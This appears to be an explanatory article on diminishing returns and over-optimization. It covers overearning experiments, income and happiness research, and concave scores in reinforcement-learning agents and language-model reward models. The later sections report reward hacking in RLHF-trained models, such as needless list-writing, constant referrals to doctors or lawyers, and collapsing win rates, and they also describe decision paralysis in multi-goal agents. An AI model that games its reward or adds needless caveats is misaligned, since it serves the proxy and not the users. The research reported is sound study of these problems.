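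The cap experiment answers part of this. If the noise or the key-pressing had been rewarding in itself, the capped participants could have continued, but they listened to less noise than the others. Watching the number of chocolates rise could still have been rewarding, because the cap stopped that too. But then one would expect the capped group to feel they had lost something, and they said they were happier.

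Hsee and colleagues defend the artificial set-up by comparing it to the ultimatum game, in which one player offers another a share of some money and the other can refuse. Researchers keep the players anonymous because people who knew each other might have other reasons to be generous. Similarly, letting people take chocolates home would give them a good reason to earn extra. This is a fair defence of the claim that people sometimes earn too much for no good reason, but it doesn't show how often they do so outside the laboratory, where they have good reasons to earn extra and can lose more than a few minutes of piano music by earning too much. Hsee told Chicago Booth Review that the team claimed only that the result might apply directly to real life, and that he hoped others would run field studies.

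*When enough is not enough* extended the work by examining who overearns. In a laboratory study with real rewards, the 153 participants overearned, as Hsee's had, and greedier people did so more. A follow-up survey of 297 people suggested that this was because greedier people found the pursuit of wealth more important, not because they minded the work less.

### Does money have an "enough"?

Four chocolates were enough because few people wanted to eat more than that in five minutes. A 2010 study by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton suggested a similar limit for income. In a survey with more than 450,000 responses, day-to-day happiness rose with income up to about $75,000 a year and then leveled off. *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000* (Killingsworth, 2021) found no such limit. Its participants reported on their phones, several times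 a day, how they felt. Their average happiness rose in a straight line with the logarithm of income, as steeply above $80,000 as below it.

The two sides then worked together, with psychologist Barbara Mellers as facilitator. In *Income and emotional well-being*, Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers (2023) reanalysed Killingsworth's data from 33,391 employed adults in the United States. They grouped participants by how happy they were compared with others on similar incomes. Among the least happy 15 to 20 percent, happiness rose with income up to about $100,000 and barely rose after that. In the middle of the range, it kept rising with the logarithm of income, and among the happiest 30 percent, it rose faster above $100,000 than below.

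Killingsworth and colleagues traced the disagreement to the questions in Kahneman and Deaton's survey, which asked people whether they had felt happy, sad or worried for much of the previous day. Most people on high incomes gave the happiest possible answers, so the survey couldn't distinguish the fairly happy from the very happy. In effect it measured unhappiness, which does stop falling at a certain income. Killingsworth and colleagues suggest that the misery left at that point may come from causes such as bereavement, heartbreak and depression, which money doesn't relieve.

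For most people, happiness keeps rising with income, but by less with each extra dollar. On a 100-point scale, median happiness is about five points higher at $250,000 than at $15,000. Income doubles roughly four times over that range, so each doubling is associated with an increase of about 1.2 points.

This gives the logarithmic rule a kind of support it lacks for most goals. If someone wants money only for the happiness it brings, the logarithm is a reasonable first guess at how to convert dollars into happiness. It is only a guess, because the study compares different people instead of following the same people as their incomes change, and happier people might earn more for other reasons. The relationship is also weak, with a correlation of 0.09. In Kahneman and Deaton's data, a fourfold difference in income mattered about as much to a person's mood as whether it was the weekend, and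 less than a third as much as a headache.

### Choosing the money anyway

In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) asked people to imagine choosing between two jobs. One pays $80,000 and allows about 7.5 hours of sleep a night. The other pays $140,000, but its unusual hours allow only about 6. On the average curve above, the extra $60,000 goes with about one point of happiness out of 100. The researchers asked which job people thought would give them a happier life and which they thought they would choose. They put this and other dilemmas to 2,699 people: patients in a doctor's waiting room in Denver, a representative sample of American adults, and students at Cornell University.

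The two answers agreed 83 percent of the time on average, so people mostly choose what they think will make them happier. When the answers differed, they tended to differ in the same direction. Among the Denver patients, 12 percent thought the job with more sleep would make them happier but chose the money, and 1 percent did the reverse. The figures were 7 and 1 percent in the national sample, and 23 and 1 percent among students who expected one job to make them happier than the other.

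In seven of the dilemmas, people could have more money or something else, such as more time, a shorter commute or a visit to their family. In all seven, more people said they would choose the money than said it would make them happier. As a check, the researchers asked students to choose between an apple and an orange. Only 5 percent of those who thought one fruit would make them happier chose the other, with no clear pattern.

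The people who chose the money may not be making a mistake. UCLA Anderson Review's *The Unhappy Quest for a Happiness Index* raises the possibility that scientists are instead misreading what people want. When Benjamin and colleagues asked the students what else would follow from each option, the four factors that best explained their choices, besides their own happiness, were a sense of purpose, control over their lives, their family's happiness and social status. The gap between choice and expected happiness was widest in a dilemma about careers. Of the students who expected a difference in happiness, 35 percent thought they would be happier following their passion but would choose the more practical path, while 3 percent did the reverse. Some of those who chose the practical path may have been thinking of parents or future children.

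Both answers in that survey were predictions about imaginary situations. The same team studied a real decision in *Can Marginal Rates of Substitution Be Inferred from Happiness Data?*, a survey of 561 American medical students who had just ranked the hospital posts where they wanted to train. The trade-offs implied by these rankings, such as between prestige and other features of a post, again differed substantially from those implied by how happy the students expected to be. The gap was smaller for questions about life satisfaction than for questions about feeling happy.

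Nobody gave Benjamin's respondents a standard to meet, which is an important difference from the chocolate experiments. Hsee and colleagues told their participants to make themselves happy and left them nothing else to gain, so those who earned too much failed at the task.

### Job seekers who want the best

People can also lose happiness while looking for a better option. *Doing Better but Feeling Worse* (Iyengar, Wells and Schwartz, 2006) followed 548 students from 11 American colleges through their final year as they looked for jobs. A questionnaire at the start measured how far they were "maximizers", who look for the best option, or "satisficers", who stop at one that is good enough. One item was about whether they check other radio stations even when they are fairly satisfied with what is on.

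The higher-scoring half of the students found jobs paying $44,515 on average, compared with $37,085 for the other half. But they rated their satisfaction with their new job at 7.02 out of 9, compared with 7.58 for the other half. They also felt more stressed, anxious and depressed throughout the search. The pattern remained after the researchers controlled for grades, subject and university rank.

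The maximizers daydreamed more about jobs they weren't pursuing and were more likely to wish they had pursued more options. Once Iyengar and colleagues accounted for both, high scorers were no longer significantly less satisfied than low scorers. So the maximizers' lower satisfaction doesn't seem to be explained by their having traded too much of something else for pay.

The comparisons of salary and satisfaction rest on only about 125 students. The students rated their jobs before starting them, and the researchers didn't measure colleagues or working conditions, so some of the better-paid jobs may have been less pleasant. The questionnaire meant to measure a wish for the best may also pick up how hard people are to please in general. For example, one item is about having a hard time finding clothes that they really love.

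### Three explanations

One possible reason people earn more than they can use is that they add up their goals in the wrong way. If they use a plain sum, the tenth chocolate counts as much as the first, so they have no reason to stop at four.

The results of the first experiment don't fit a plain sum, which would make the trade between chocolates and music the same for every key press. Someone should then either press throughout or not at all. Better pay can only make pressing more attractive, so the high earners should have listened to at least as many noises as the low earners, but on average they listened to fewer. The joke experiment also counts against a plain sum. Asking people how many jokes they wanted gave them no information about how to weigh jokes against music, yet they stopped almost exactly where they should have.

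Another possibility is that people mistake the means for the end, so they try to earn more chocolates even though they can only enjoy the ones they eat. This would explain why greedier people, who care more about wealth for its own sake, overearn more. It also fits the cap experiment, in which people listened to less noise once it no longer earned them anything.

People could make this mistake while following a concave rule perfectly. Suppose someone could fit 500 noises into the five minutes, a figure chosen only for illustration, and maximizes the logarithm of chocolates earned plus the logarithm of the time left for music. With equal weights, this rule divides the time evenly whatever the rate of pay, as in the ten-hour example, and however many noises would fit. This person would listen to 250 noises in either group and earn 12.5 chocolates at the high rate or 2.1 at the low rate. The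 real participants earned 10.7 and 2.5.

Hsee and colleagues' own explanation is habit, which they call "mindless accumulation" and describe as working until one feels tired instead of until one has enough. They point out that people did about the same amount of work at both rates, but the logarithmic example shows that someone calculating carefully could do that too. The joke experiment is better evidence, because someone who had thought it over and wanted to earn as many jokes as possible would have had little reason to change their mind when asked for a number.

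The question also reminded people that the jokes were for reading, so it could have corrected a confusion of means and ends. The two explanations may be nearly equivalent in this task, since a person who isn't thinking about the second phase can judge only by the number on the screen.

Habit doesn't explain the choices between jobs well. Many of Benjamin's respondents considered both which job they would choose and which would make them happier, and some still chose the one they expected to make them less happy. The students' answers about purpose, control, family and status suggest that at least some of them wanted the money for other things, though some may have valued it for its own sake.

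### Would a cap or a concave score have helped?

The cap helped in the laboratory, even though the researchers set it well above the seven chocolates that people ate. A cap of seven would have spared people more noise. But setting a cap requires knowing how much is enough, and Killingsworth and colleagues found no such level of income for most people. Even the least happy, who seem to gain little from earning more than $100,000, might want the extra money for their children.

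A concave score would have helped the high earners only if it measured the pleasure of eating the chocolates rather than the number earned. The logarithm of chocolates earned keeps rising, which is why the person in the example earns 12.5. A score for pleasure would rise until about the fourth chocolate and then stay flat. With that score, even a plain sum of the pleasure from chocolates and the pleasure from music would be highest at 80 noises, provided the first four chocolates were worth the music given up for them. The participants' enjoyment already levelled off this way, but they needed to think about it before they started. In the joke experiment, a single question was enough to make them do so.

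The job seekers had a different problem, which a concave score for salary wouldn't necessarily remove. It would make high pay count for less against, say, shorter hours, but someone who maximizes that score still wants the best job and can still regret the ones they didn't pursue. A rule for when to stop looking addresses this more directly, though it might lower their salary. Iyengar and colleagues' results can't show whether a maximizer who adopted such a rule would feel any better.

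The logarithm is more useful for a choice like the one between the two jobs. It converts $60,000 a year into about one point of happiness, which a person can weigh against an hour and a half of sleep a night. But the respondents who chose the money despite expecting to be happier with more sleep had already made that comparison.

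## Simulated agents trained with concave scores

Nobody can look up which rule a person is following when they earn too many chocolates, but researchers write a simulated agent's score themselves. They can change only the score's curve and see what the agent does differently.

The agents in this section learn by *reinforcement learning*, a form of trial and error. At each step, the agent takes an action and receives a numerical reward. In the simplest version, it estimates the total reward that will follow each action in each situation, corrects these estimates with experience, and comes to pick the actions with the highest estimates. An agent with several goals can keep a separate estimate for each one. Its designers must then decide how to combine the estimates, and they usually add them up.

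### Two curves

Matthias Rolf, a computer scientist at Oxford Brookes University, proposed a concave rule instead, in which the agent picks the action with the highest value of

$$-\sum_i e^{-x_i}$$

where $x_i$ is the expected total reward for goal $i$. The lowest level dominates this sum. For example, (2, 2) scores −0.27 and (100, 0) scores −1, so the agent prefers a little of both goals to a great deal of one.

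*Getting Priorities Right* (Al-Husaini and Rolf, 2022) tested a version of this rule on an agent that had to keep up its energy and health and also got a reward for visiting unfamiliar squares of a grid. When the agent added up its rewards, it fixated on exploring, took unnecessary risks and tended to abandon its energy and health. With the exponential rule, it explored reliably and maintained both. But the paper also subtracted 5 from the energy and health levels before applying the curve, to give them priority. This is equivalent to giving each of them 148 times the weight of exploring, so the curve may not account for all of the improvement.

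Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021), in *Improving performance in multi-objective decision-making in Bottles environments with soft maximin approaches*, kept the exponential for losses and used a logarithm for gains:

$$f(x) = \begin{cases} \ln(x+1) & \text{if } x > 0 \\ 1 - e^{-x} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The agent applies this split function to each goal and adds the results. *Maximin* means maximizing the lowest level, and Smith and colleagues call their rules "soft" because the other levels still count. A gain of 8 on one goal scores the same as a gain of 2 on each of two goals.

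Losses are much harder to make up. A loss of 1 on one goal cancels a gain of 4.6 on another, a loss of 2 cancels a gain of 594, and a loss of 3 cancels a gain of about 194 million. Rolf's rule is stricter still because, starting from zero, a gain on one goal adds at most 1 point, so it can't make up for a loss of more than 0.69 on another.

### Bottles, doors and a box

Smith and colleagues tested the split function in four small grid worlds. In each, the agent gets one reward for finishing a task quickly and a separate penalty for side effects.

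In two of the tasks, the agent carries bottles along a short corridor and sometimes drops one. In one it can pick the bottle up again, and in the other the bottle breaks. In the doors task, the agent can walk around a corridor in 10 moves or go through some doors in 6, or in 8 if it closes them behind it. In the last task, a box blocks the agent's way. The quickest route pushes the box into a corner, where it stays stuck, while a slower route avoids this.

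The main comparison was with a *thresholded* agent, which Peter Vamplew and colleagues had developed and tuned on the same tasks. It compares actions by their side effects first, counting improvements only up to a set threshold, and uses the task reward to choose among actions that tie. Each agent trained for 5,000 attempts, and the researchers repeated the whole process 100 times. They scored the agents on a measure that the agents never received as a reward. It subtracts 50 points for each bottle left on the way, 10 for an open door and 25 for each wall the box ends up touching.

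By the end of training, the split-function and thresholded agents did equally well in every task except the box. The averages over the whole of training, which also reflect mistakes made while learning, differ more:

| Task | Split function | Thresholded | Plain sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakable bottles | 6.5 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Unbreakable bottles | 28.0 | 27.1 | 28.8 |
| Doors | 4.4 | 3.9 | −0.5 |
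| Box | −10.3 | 10.8 | −15.0 |

In the task with breakable bottles, the split-function agent learned much faster than the thresholded agent. Early in training, the thresholded agent was still trying many actions at random, so every way of finishing the task carried too high a risk of side effects. As a result, it sometimes stopped making progress. In some repetitions, its deliveries levelled off at around attempt 2,000 and caught up only at around 4,000. The split-function agent always gave some weight to both goals and kept learning about both.

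But the split-function agent failed badly on the box task. Smith and colleagues suggest that getting the side effects right before pursuing the reward may be especially important in this task. Their rescaling tests support the simpler explanation that the penalty was too small. They multiplied each of the two rewards in turn by 0.01, 0.1, 10 and 100. With the side-effect penalty ten times as large, the split-function agent scored 10.9 on the box task, slightly above the thresholded agent.

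No single scale suited every task. Making the penalty 100 times as large lowered the split-function agent's score with breakable bottles from 6.5 to −3.5, because the exponential greatly magnifies large losses. When the researchers instead made the task reward 100 times as large, the score was still 6.4, because the logarithm flattens large gains. The Atkinson index has the same problem with units, and here the choice of units determines whether the agent learns the task at all.

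The plain sum also did well when the penalty was 100 times as large, scoring 6.1 on breakable bottles and 10.9 on the box. A designer who knew the right weight would have gained little from the curve in these two tasks. The case for the split function is that designers often don't know the right weight, but it also failed at some scales in the box task.

Smith and colleagues thought the split function helped because it responds to small changes everywhere, not just below a threshold. To test this, they rounded the goal levels before applying the curve. Rounding the side-effect level to the nearest whole number lowered the breakable-bottles score to 4.1, and rounding to the nearest 100 lowered it to 1.4, close to the thresholded agent's 1.8. These results fit their explanation, but rounding to the nearest 100 erases almost all the information in such a small task, so any agent would score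 poorly.

### Food, drink and gold

The same researchers later compared the split function with Rolf's exponential rule in an endless task that Rolf had designed. The agent moves between a food square and a drink square, with an empty square between them. A step on the food square adds 0.1 food but uses up 0.09 drink. A step on the drink square adds 0.02 drink but uses up 0.018 food.

With a plain sum, each step on the food square gains 0.01 overall and each step on the drink square gains 0.002, so the best plan is to stay on the food square and never drink. After 100 steps the agent has gained 10 food and lost 9 drink, and its total has risen by 1. In the experiments, the agent with the plain sum settled on one resource. The exponential and split-function agents alternated between food and drink and behaved similarly.

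The researchers then added a gold square. Each step on it gives the agent gold and uses up 0.018 food and 0.09 drink, but the agent never loses gold it has collected. They repeatedly doubled the gold per step, from 0.1 to 1.6, and ran each version for 20,000 steps. The agents' behaviour had settled by the last 5,000 steps.

At first, the exponential agent visited gold more often as gold became more valuable. Its visits peaked when a step brought between 0.2 and 0.4 gold, then fell. At 1.6 gold per step, it spent only 40 of the last 5,000 steps on the gold square. The split-function agent collected 413 more gold than the exponential agent did at that value, but had slightly less food and drink. It gained close to 100 gold per 1,000 steps, while its food and drink averaged about −2.

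A simplified version of the task shows why a richer gold square can get fewer visits. Suppose each step there brings $g$ gold and uses up 0.1 of one other resource, and both levels start at zero. After $n$ steps, the exponential score is $-e^{-gn} - e^{0.1n}$, which is highest when

$$n = \frac{\ln(10g)}{g + 0.1}$$

The table compares this with the best number of steps under the split function, allowing fractions of a step.

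| Gold per step | Exponential: steps on gold | Split function: steps on gold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| 0.4 | 2.8 | 4.1 |
| 0.8 | 2.3 | 4.9 |
| 1.6 | 1.6 | 5.3 |

With the exponential, the first 2 or 3 units of gold earn most of the single point that gold can add. Once each step brings 1.6 units, the agent earns most of that point in fewer steps and goes back to looking after the other resource. It still collects more gold, about 2.6 units compared with 1.1 when $g$ was 0.4. The logarithm has no upper limit, so under the split function the visits keep increasing, towards a maximum of 5.7. The researchers guessed that these visits would also fall if gold became valuable enough, but that doesn't happen in this version. With a plain sum and any $g$ above 0.1, the agent never leaves the gold.

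### Moderate, or underperforming?

In the simplified version, more gold always means less of the other resource, so both agents are on the Pareto frontier and neither wastes anything, although it looks odd to visit gold less often because it has become more valuable. The agents differ in how much gold is best under their scores.

Whether the exponential agent is right depends on what the gold is for. If three units pay for a medicine and the agent has nothing else to buy, the exponential agent is right to stop there, and the split-function agent runs down its food and drink for gold it can't use. If gold is more like savings, an agent that gives up 413 units to avoid a small shortage of food and drink is making a poor trade. Both agents follow the instruction to use diminishing returns, so which of them is over-optimizing depends on the shape of the curve, and that shape has to come from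 facts about gold.

Agents can also waste many steps in the full task. At the highest gold value, the exponential agent spent 1,855 of the last 5,000 steps on the empty square, compared with 1,620 for the split-function agent. The researchers think the exponential agent kept walking back and forth to stay balanced at every moment, much as people lose time by switching between tasks. Pihlakas had warned that target ranges could cause this problem.

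The exponential agent probably could have collected more gold without ending up with less food or drink. Replacing the food and drink used in one step on the gold square takes about 5 steps on the food square and 28 on the drink square, because each of these squares uses up the other resource. Ignoring walking, the agent could therefore spend up to 146 of every 5,000 steps on gold without running down its food or drink. It spent 40, and the walking it couldn't avoid probably doesn't explain the whole gap. A concave rule avoids waste only by the measure the agent is using. This agent's record of the past gave less weight to older rewards, so a plan that was efficient over 5,000 steps could look unbalanced along the way.

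### Too many goals to act

The experiments used two or three goals. *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values* (Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas, 2021) points out that with dozens of goals, almost any action will set back at least one. If an action has an independent 10 percent chance of harming each of 50 goals, the chance that it harms none of them is about half a percent. An agent that judges each action by its worst effect, and counts doing nothing as zero, will therefore nearly always do nothing, which the paper calls *decision paralysis*.

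A soft maximin rule reduces the problem because enough small gains can outweigh a small loss. Larger losses still act as vetoes because the exponential grows so quickly. The researchers therefore suggest that the agent ask a human when it has no other usable plan and the concave rule vetoes an action that a plain sum would have chosen.

Suppose the only alternative to doing nothing is an action that gains 10 on one goal and loses 3 on another. The plain sum is 7, which favours acting, but the split function gives −16.7, which favours doing nothing. Because the two rules disagree, the agent should ask. If the gain were only 1, both rules would reject the action and the agent would not need to ask.

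This is a sensible use of the disagreement because it identifies cases where a large benefit comes with a serious loss, but the researchers have not tested it. How often the agent asks would depend on the scale of each goal, because multiplying a penalty by 10 can turn a minor drawback into a veto. An agent with dozens of badly scaled goals might have to ask about nearly everything.

### Remembering what it already has

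An agent with a concave score over totals also has to remember what it has already collected. *AETDICE* (Kim, Suh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a run's score is the sum of the logarithms of its final totals on two goals. The agent can reach (9, 1), (4, 4) or (1, 9), and (4, 4) is best, with a score of log 16 against log 9 for the others.

Now suppose the agent had collected 2 units of the first goal earlier in the run. The final totals become (11, 1), (6, 4) and (3, 9), and the third option is best, scoring log 27 against log 24 for the second. The agent's position and available actions are the same as before, so it needs its past totals to choose correctly. With a plain sum, it wouldn't need them, because the 2 units would add the same amount to every option.

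Skalse and Abate, in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove that the standard kind of reward, a single number that ignores the past, cannot express most tasks with several objectives. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, shows that even a plain sum, which has no curvature, can require a reward that depends on the past when one goal discounts the future more steeply than another.

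In Pitis's example, an agent chooses each day between work and play. A day of play is worth 0.5 and a day of work 0.3, but the value of play halves with each day of delay, while the value of work falls by only 10 percent. Working forever is worth 3.00, and playing for one day before working forever is worth 3.20, so the agent plays today and plans to start work tomorrow. The next day it faces the same choice and plays again. It ends up playing forever, which is worth 1.00, the worst of the plans Pitis compares. An agent that remembered it had already played for a day could stick to the plan.

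Kim and colleagues include the agent's past totals in its description of the situation and reward it at each step for the increase in its score. They test this on a simulated taxi that serves two groups of passengers in distant parts of a grid. Each delivery for the first group earns 60. When the score uses logarithms, the second such delivery adds 0.69 to it, and the fourth adds only 0.29. These increases sum to the score for the whole run, so standard learning methods can handle them. But the agent must learn what to do for each combination of place and past totals, so the fixed set of recorded runs used to train it has to cover many more cases.

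### Each step, each run, or the average

Designers also have to decide what the curve applies to. Smith and colleagues repeated their first experiment with the split function applied to each reward as it arrived, instead of to the estimated totals. The agent lost its advantage in the breakable bottles task, and in the doors task it did much worse than the thresholded agent.

They had expected the two methods to differ only in the speed of learning, but the methods can also disagree in the long run. For example, if a trip takes eight steps, each of which loses 1 point, and reaching the goal earns 50, the trip totals 42 points, which the split function turns into 3.8. When the function is applied at each step instead, the goal scores 3.9 and the eight steps score −13.7, so the same trip scores −9.8.

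The curve can also apply to the average over many runs (*ex ante*) instead of to each run (*ex post*). As with the coin tosses earlier, scoring the average can favour a random choice between two lopsided outcomes. When Kim and colleagues scored each run, the taxi served both groups in every run. When they scored the average, it served only one group per run, and the group varied between runs. Halfway through a run, after serving the first group three times, the taxi scored on each run switched to the second group, while the taxi scored on the average kept serving the first.

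Someone who warns against over-optimizing usually has a single life or a single project in mind, so the average is the wrong thing to score. If one person gives up all their relationships for work, their life doesn't become balanced when someone else gives up work for relationships. Scoring the average makes more sense for a taxi company, which may care only that both groups get enough rides over a month. Kim and colleagues also tested a family of scores between the two and found that the taxi's behaviour shifted gradually from one pattern to the other.

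Scoring the average is technically harder because the agent has to estimate the average from samples. Suppose a total is equally likely to be 1 or 9. The average is 5, and its natural logarithm is 1.61. If the agent takes the logarithm of one sample at a time, it gets 1.10 on average, which is too low. Larger batches reduce the error but use more data. *Breaking the Bias Barrier in Concave Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a method that reduces the error as large batches do, but with little extra data. It needs about as much data as ordinary reinforcement learning, where halving the error takes roughly four times as many samples.

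Some problems need more than one timescale at once. *It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) describes three workers who share three jobs involving a toxic substance. A large dose in one day is harmful, but so is a moderate dose every day for a month or for years. The researchers trained agents to draw up monthly schedules, using a curve that penalizes doses above a limit.

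| What the curve applies to | Resulting schedule |
|---|---|
| Each day | Workers mostly stay at the jobs that suit their skills |
| Each month | Workers rotate, with everyone near the monthly limit but sometimes over the daily one |
| The average over months | The two most experienced workers stay under the limit and the third is "sacrificed" |
| All three, multiplied together | The third worker does the most toxic job even more often |

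Mertens and colleagues conclude that existing methods each handle one timescale, and that combining them is an open problem. Their experiment used three training runs per method, and they offer it only as a proof of concept.

Their curve is S-shaped rather than concave throughout, which probably explains some of the sacrifice. Once a worker is far over the limit, further exposure barely lowers the score. A concave alternative would subtract the square of each worker's average daily dose. If everyone stayed at the job that suits them, the doses would be about 17.5, 10 and 8, for a total penalty of about 470. If the least experienced worker always did the most toxic job, their dose alone would be 56, for a penalty of 3,136.

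## Diminishing returns in the rewards that train language models

The designers of these simulated agents could write down what a broken bottle or a unit of gold was worth. Nobody has a formula for a helpful answer, so the developers of language models estimate one from human judgements. They show people a prompt with two responses, ask which is better, and use the answers to train a *reward model*, a second network that scores responses. Under the usual assumption, called the Bradley–Terry model, the difference between two scores predicts how often people prefer one response to the other:

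$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores, and σ is the sigmoid function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. If the scores are equal, people pick each response half the time. They pick the higher-scoring response 73 percent of the time when it leads by 1 point, and 99 percent of the time when it leads by 4.6 points.

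Developers then use reinforcement learning to make high-scoring responses more likely. They can trust the reward model only on responses like the ones people judged, so they subtract a penalty from the reward when the model drifts from its starting point. The penalty is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over the new model's responses, of the logarithm of each response's new probability divided by its probability under the starting model. Many developers train separate reward models for qualities such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and they usually combine the scores in a weighted sum.

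### Why the curve matters even for one reward

With a single goal, a concave function doesn't change which option is best, but training also has a second goal, which is to stay close to the starting model. The transformation changes how much drift a better response is worth. If $u$ is the reward and λ is the strength of the penalty, the ideal trained model gives response $y$ to prompt $x$ the probability

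$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{u(x,y)/\lambda}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting model. Suppose λ is 1 and two responses start out equally likely. If one scores 2 points more than the other, training makes it 7.4 times as likely. If a transformation shrinks the gap to 0.1 points, the ranking is the same but the better response ends up only 1.1 times as likely.

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, used this formula to work out which transformation is the right one. They assume the developer wants the starting model's own responses, filtered so that only good ones remain. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a response given that it is good is proportional to $\pi_0(y \mid x)$ times the chance that it is good. With λ at 1, this matches the formula above if $u$ is the logarithm of that chance. (Other values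 of λ make the filter stricter or looser.)

It remains to say what "good" means. Wang and colleagues call a response good if people would prefer it to a chosen reference response. The reward model already gives the chance of this, which leads to the *log-sigmoid transformation*:

$$u(x,y) = \log \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r^{\text{ref}}(x)\big)$$

If the verdicts on a response's several qualities are independent, the probability that it is good on all of them is the product of the separate probabilities. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so the developer can transform each reward into the log-probability that the response is good on that quality, then add the results as a logical "and" to get the log-probability that it is good on all of them.

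This is the logarithmic rule that UNDP uses for its Human Development Index, with the goal level measured as the chance of beating the reference. It is better justified than most concave rules because the logarithm follows from a stated aim rather than a general preference for balance.

The derivation also helps put scores on a common scale. The zero of a Bradley–Terry score is arbitrary, since adding 5 points to the score of every response to a prompt changes none of the predicted preferences. Subtracting the reference score removes this arbitrary amount. The unit is the same for every quality, but it measures how reliably people prefer one response to another, not how much better that response is. If two responses differ only by one spelling mistake, the one without it might win 99 percent of comparisons despite being only slightly better.

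### Two worked examples

Suppose one response has a 99 percent chance of beating the reference and another has a 99.9 percent chance. Their raw scores are 4.6 and 6.9 points above the reference, so training on raw rewards with λ at 1 multiplies the second response's probability relative to the first by e^2.3, or about 10. With transformed rewards, the factor is 0.999/0.99, or about 1.01. Wang and colleagues doubt that a reward model can reliably tell two such responses apart, and if it can't, the tenfold shift mostly reflects noise.

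The second example compares two responses on two qualities. The balanced response has a 90 percent chance of beating the reference on each, while the lopsided one has a 45 percent chance on the first and 99 percent on the second. Raising e to a raw score gives the odds of beating the reference, so adding raw scores multiplies the odds. The product is 9 × 9 = 81 for the balanced response and 0.82 × 99 = 81 for the lopsided one, so training on raw rewards favors neither. With transformed rewards, the chance of being good on both qualities is 0.81 for the balanced response and 0.45 for the lopsided one, which favors the balanced response by a factor of about 1.8.

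The transformed reward can never rise above zero, which limits how far one quality can make up for another. If a response is level with both references, extra helpfulness can add at most 0.69 points, enough to offset a fall of at most 1.1 points in the raw harmlessness score.

The independence assumption is often wrong. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) objects that adding up criteria separately ignores how they depend on one another. This hardly matters in the example above, because the balanced response has between an 80 and a 90 percent chance of being good on both qualities, and the lopsided one between 44 and 45 percent, regardless of how the two verdicts are related. It matters more when there are many qualities. A response with a 90 percent chance on each of ten qualities has a 35 percent chance of passing them all if the verdicts are independent, but a 90 percent chance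 if they always agree.

### Less reward hacking, and more balance

Wang and colleagues tested the transformation on a small version of Google's PaLM 2, with reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. They trained many versions with different drift penalties, then evaluated them with a larger reward model not used in training and by asking a larger PaLM 2 model which response was better. For helpfulness alone and for harmlessness alone, transformed rewards gave better results than raw ones by both measures at every amount of drift.

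Among models that had drifted about equally far, those trained on transformed rewards gave fewer responses with very low scores and fewer with very high ones. The models trained on raw rewards had also learned shortcuts, a symptom of *reward hacking*, which means exploiting flaws in the reward model. Those trained for helpfulness wrote too many lists, and those trained for harmlessness kept telling users to consult a doctor, therapist or lawyer. Both habits were much weaker with transformed rewards.

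To test the two qualities together, the researchers compared the transformed sum with a weighted sum of raw rewards, using the best of nine weights. A response counted as a success if it beat the starting model's median on both qualities. The transformed sum did better even when the researchers skipped training and picked the best of up to 191 responses from the starting model. This method leaves little room for reward hacking, so they credit the gain to the transformed sum acting as an "and", which discourages fixation on one quality. The advantage was much larger when the trained models had drifted far from the starting model, because reward hacking worsened the raw sum's results.

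The definition of success favours the transformed sum because it requires responses to be both helpful and harmless, which is what the transformed sum is designed to achieve. A developer who would accept slightly less harmlessness for far more helpfulness might judge the results differently. The larger reward model was also trained on the same human judgements as the smaller ones, so it could miss mistakes in those judgements.

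Wang and colleagues also tested the two steps of the transformation separately. Subtracting the reference without applying the curve made no difference. Applying the curve without the reference, which amounts to setting the reference at zero for every prompt, gave worse results than raw rewards. So diminishing returns helped only when they set in at a sensible level.

### A curve or a ceiling?

In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested the log-sigmoid against other transformations of a single reward. They trained Gemma2-2B, a model with about two billion parameters, and used another language model to compare its responses with those of the starting model. The table gives some of their results after one pass through the training data, with win rates corrected for length. MT-Bench is a separate test scored out of 10.

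| Reward | Shape | Win rate | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | | 50% | 4.6 |
| Raw | Straight line, no limits | 0.1% | 1.9 |
| Log-sigmoid | Concave, with a ceiling but no floor | 47.6% | 4.8 |
| Min–max | Straight line, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 | 67.0% | 4.9 |
| Sigmoid | S-shaped, between 0 and 1 | 70.8% | 5.1 |

The log-sigmoid did far better than the raw reward, but it didn't stop the hacking. The reward kept rising during training while the win rate fell.

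The two best methods in the table aren't concave rules. The sigmoid, which is Fu and colleagues' own proposal, flattens at both ends. An extra point of raw score is worth about 0.1 both for a response 2 points below the reference and for one 2 points above it. Under the log-sigmoid, the same improvement is worth about 0.9 for the poor response and 0.1 for the good one. So the sigmoid did best without giving the worst responses special priority.

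The min–max method's benefit is harder to explain by diminishing returns, because the method only subtracts the lowest reward seen so far and divides by the range. Dividing every reward by 10 has the same effect on the ideal model as making the drift penalty ten times as strong. Fu and colleagues used a weak penalty in their main comparison and found separately that a stronger one lowered the reward but improved the win rate. Much of the benefit here may therefore come from making rewards smaller. Smaller rewards can't fully explain the results of Wang and colleagues, because models trained on their transformed rewards also won at equal drift.

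Fu and colleagues also tried the sigmoid on larger models. With raw rewards, the win rate of Gemma2-9B collapsed to zero, and Llama 3.1 8B collapsed as well. With the sigmoid, Gemma2-9B stayed stable and Llama's win rate stayed above 60 percent. A third model, Qwen3-4B, improved gradually with either reward.

According to the paper, the sigmoid has only a limited effect on the best model reached at any point in training, so a developer who stopped at the right moment could do nearly as well with raw rewards. Its main benefit is to prolong the period when the model performs well, which makes the moment of stopping matter less. Here, "do not over-optimize" is advice about when to stop, and the bounded reward makes it easier to follow.

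### The Inada transformation

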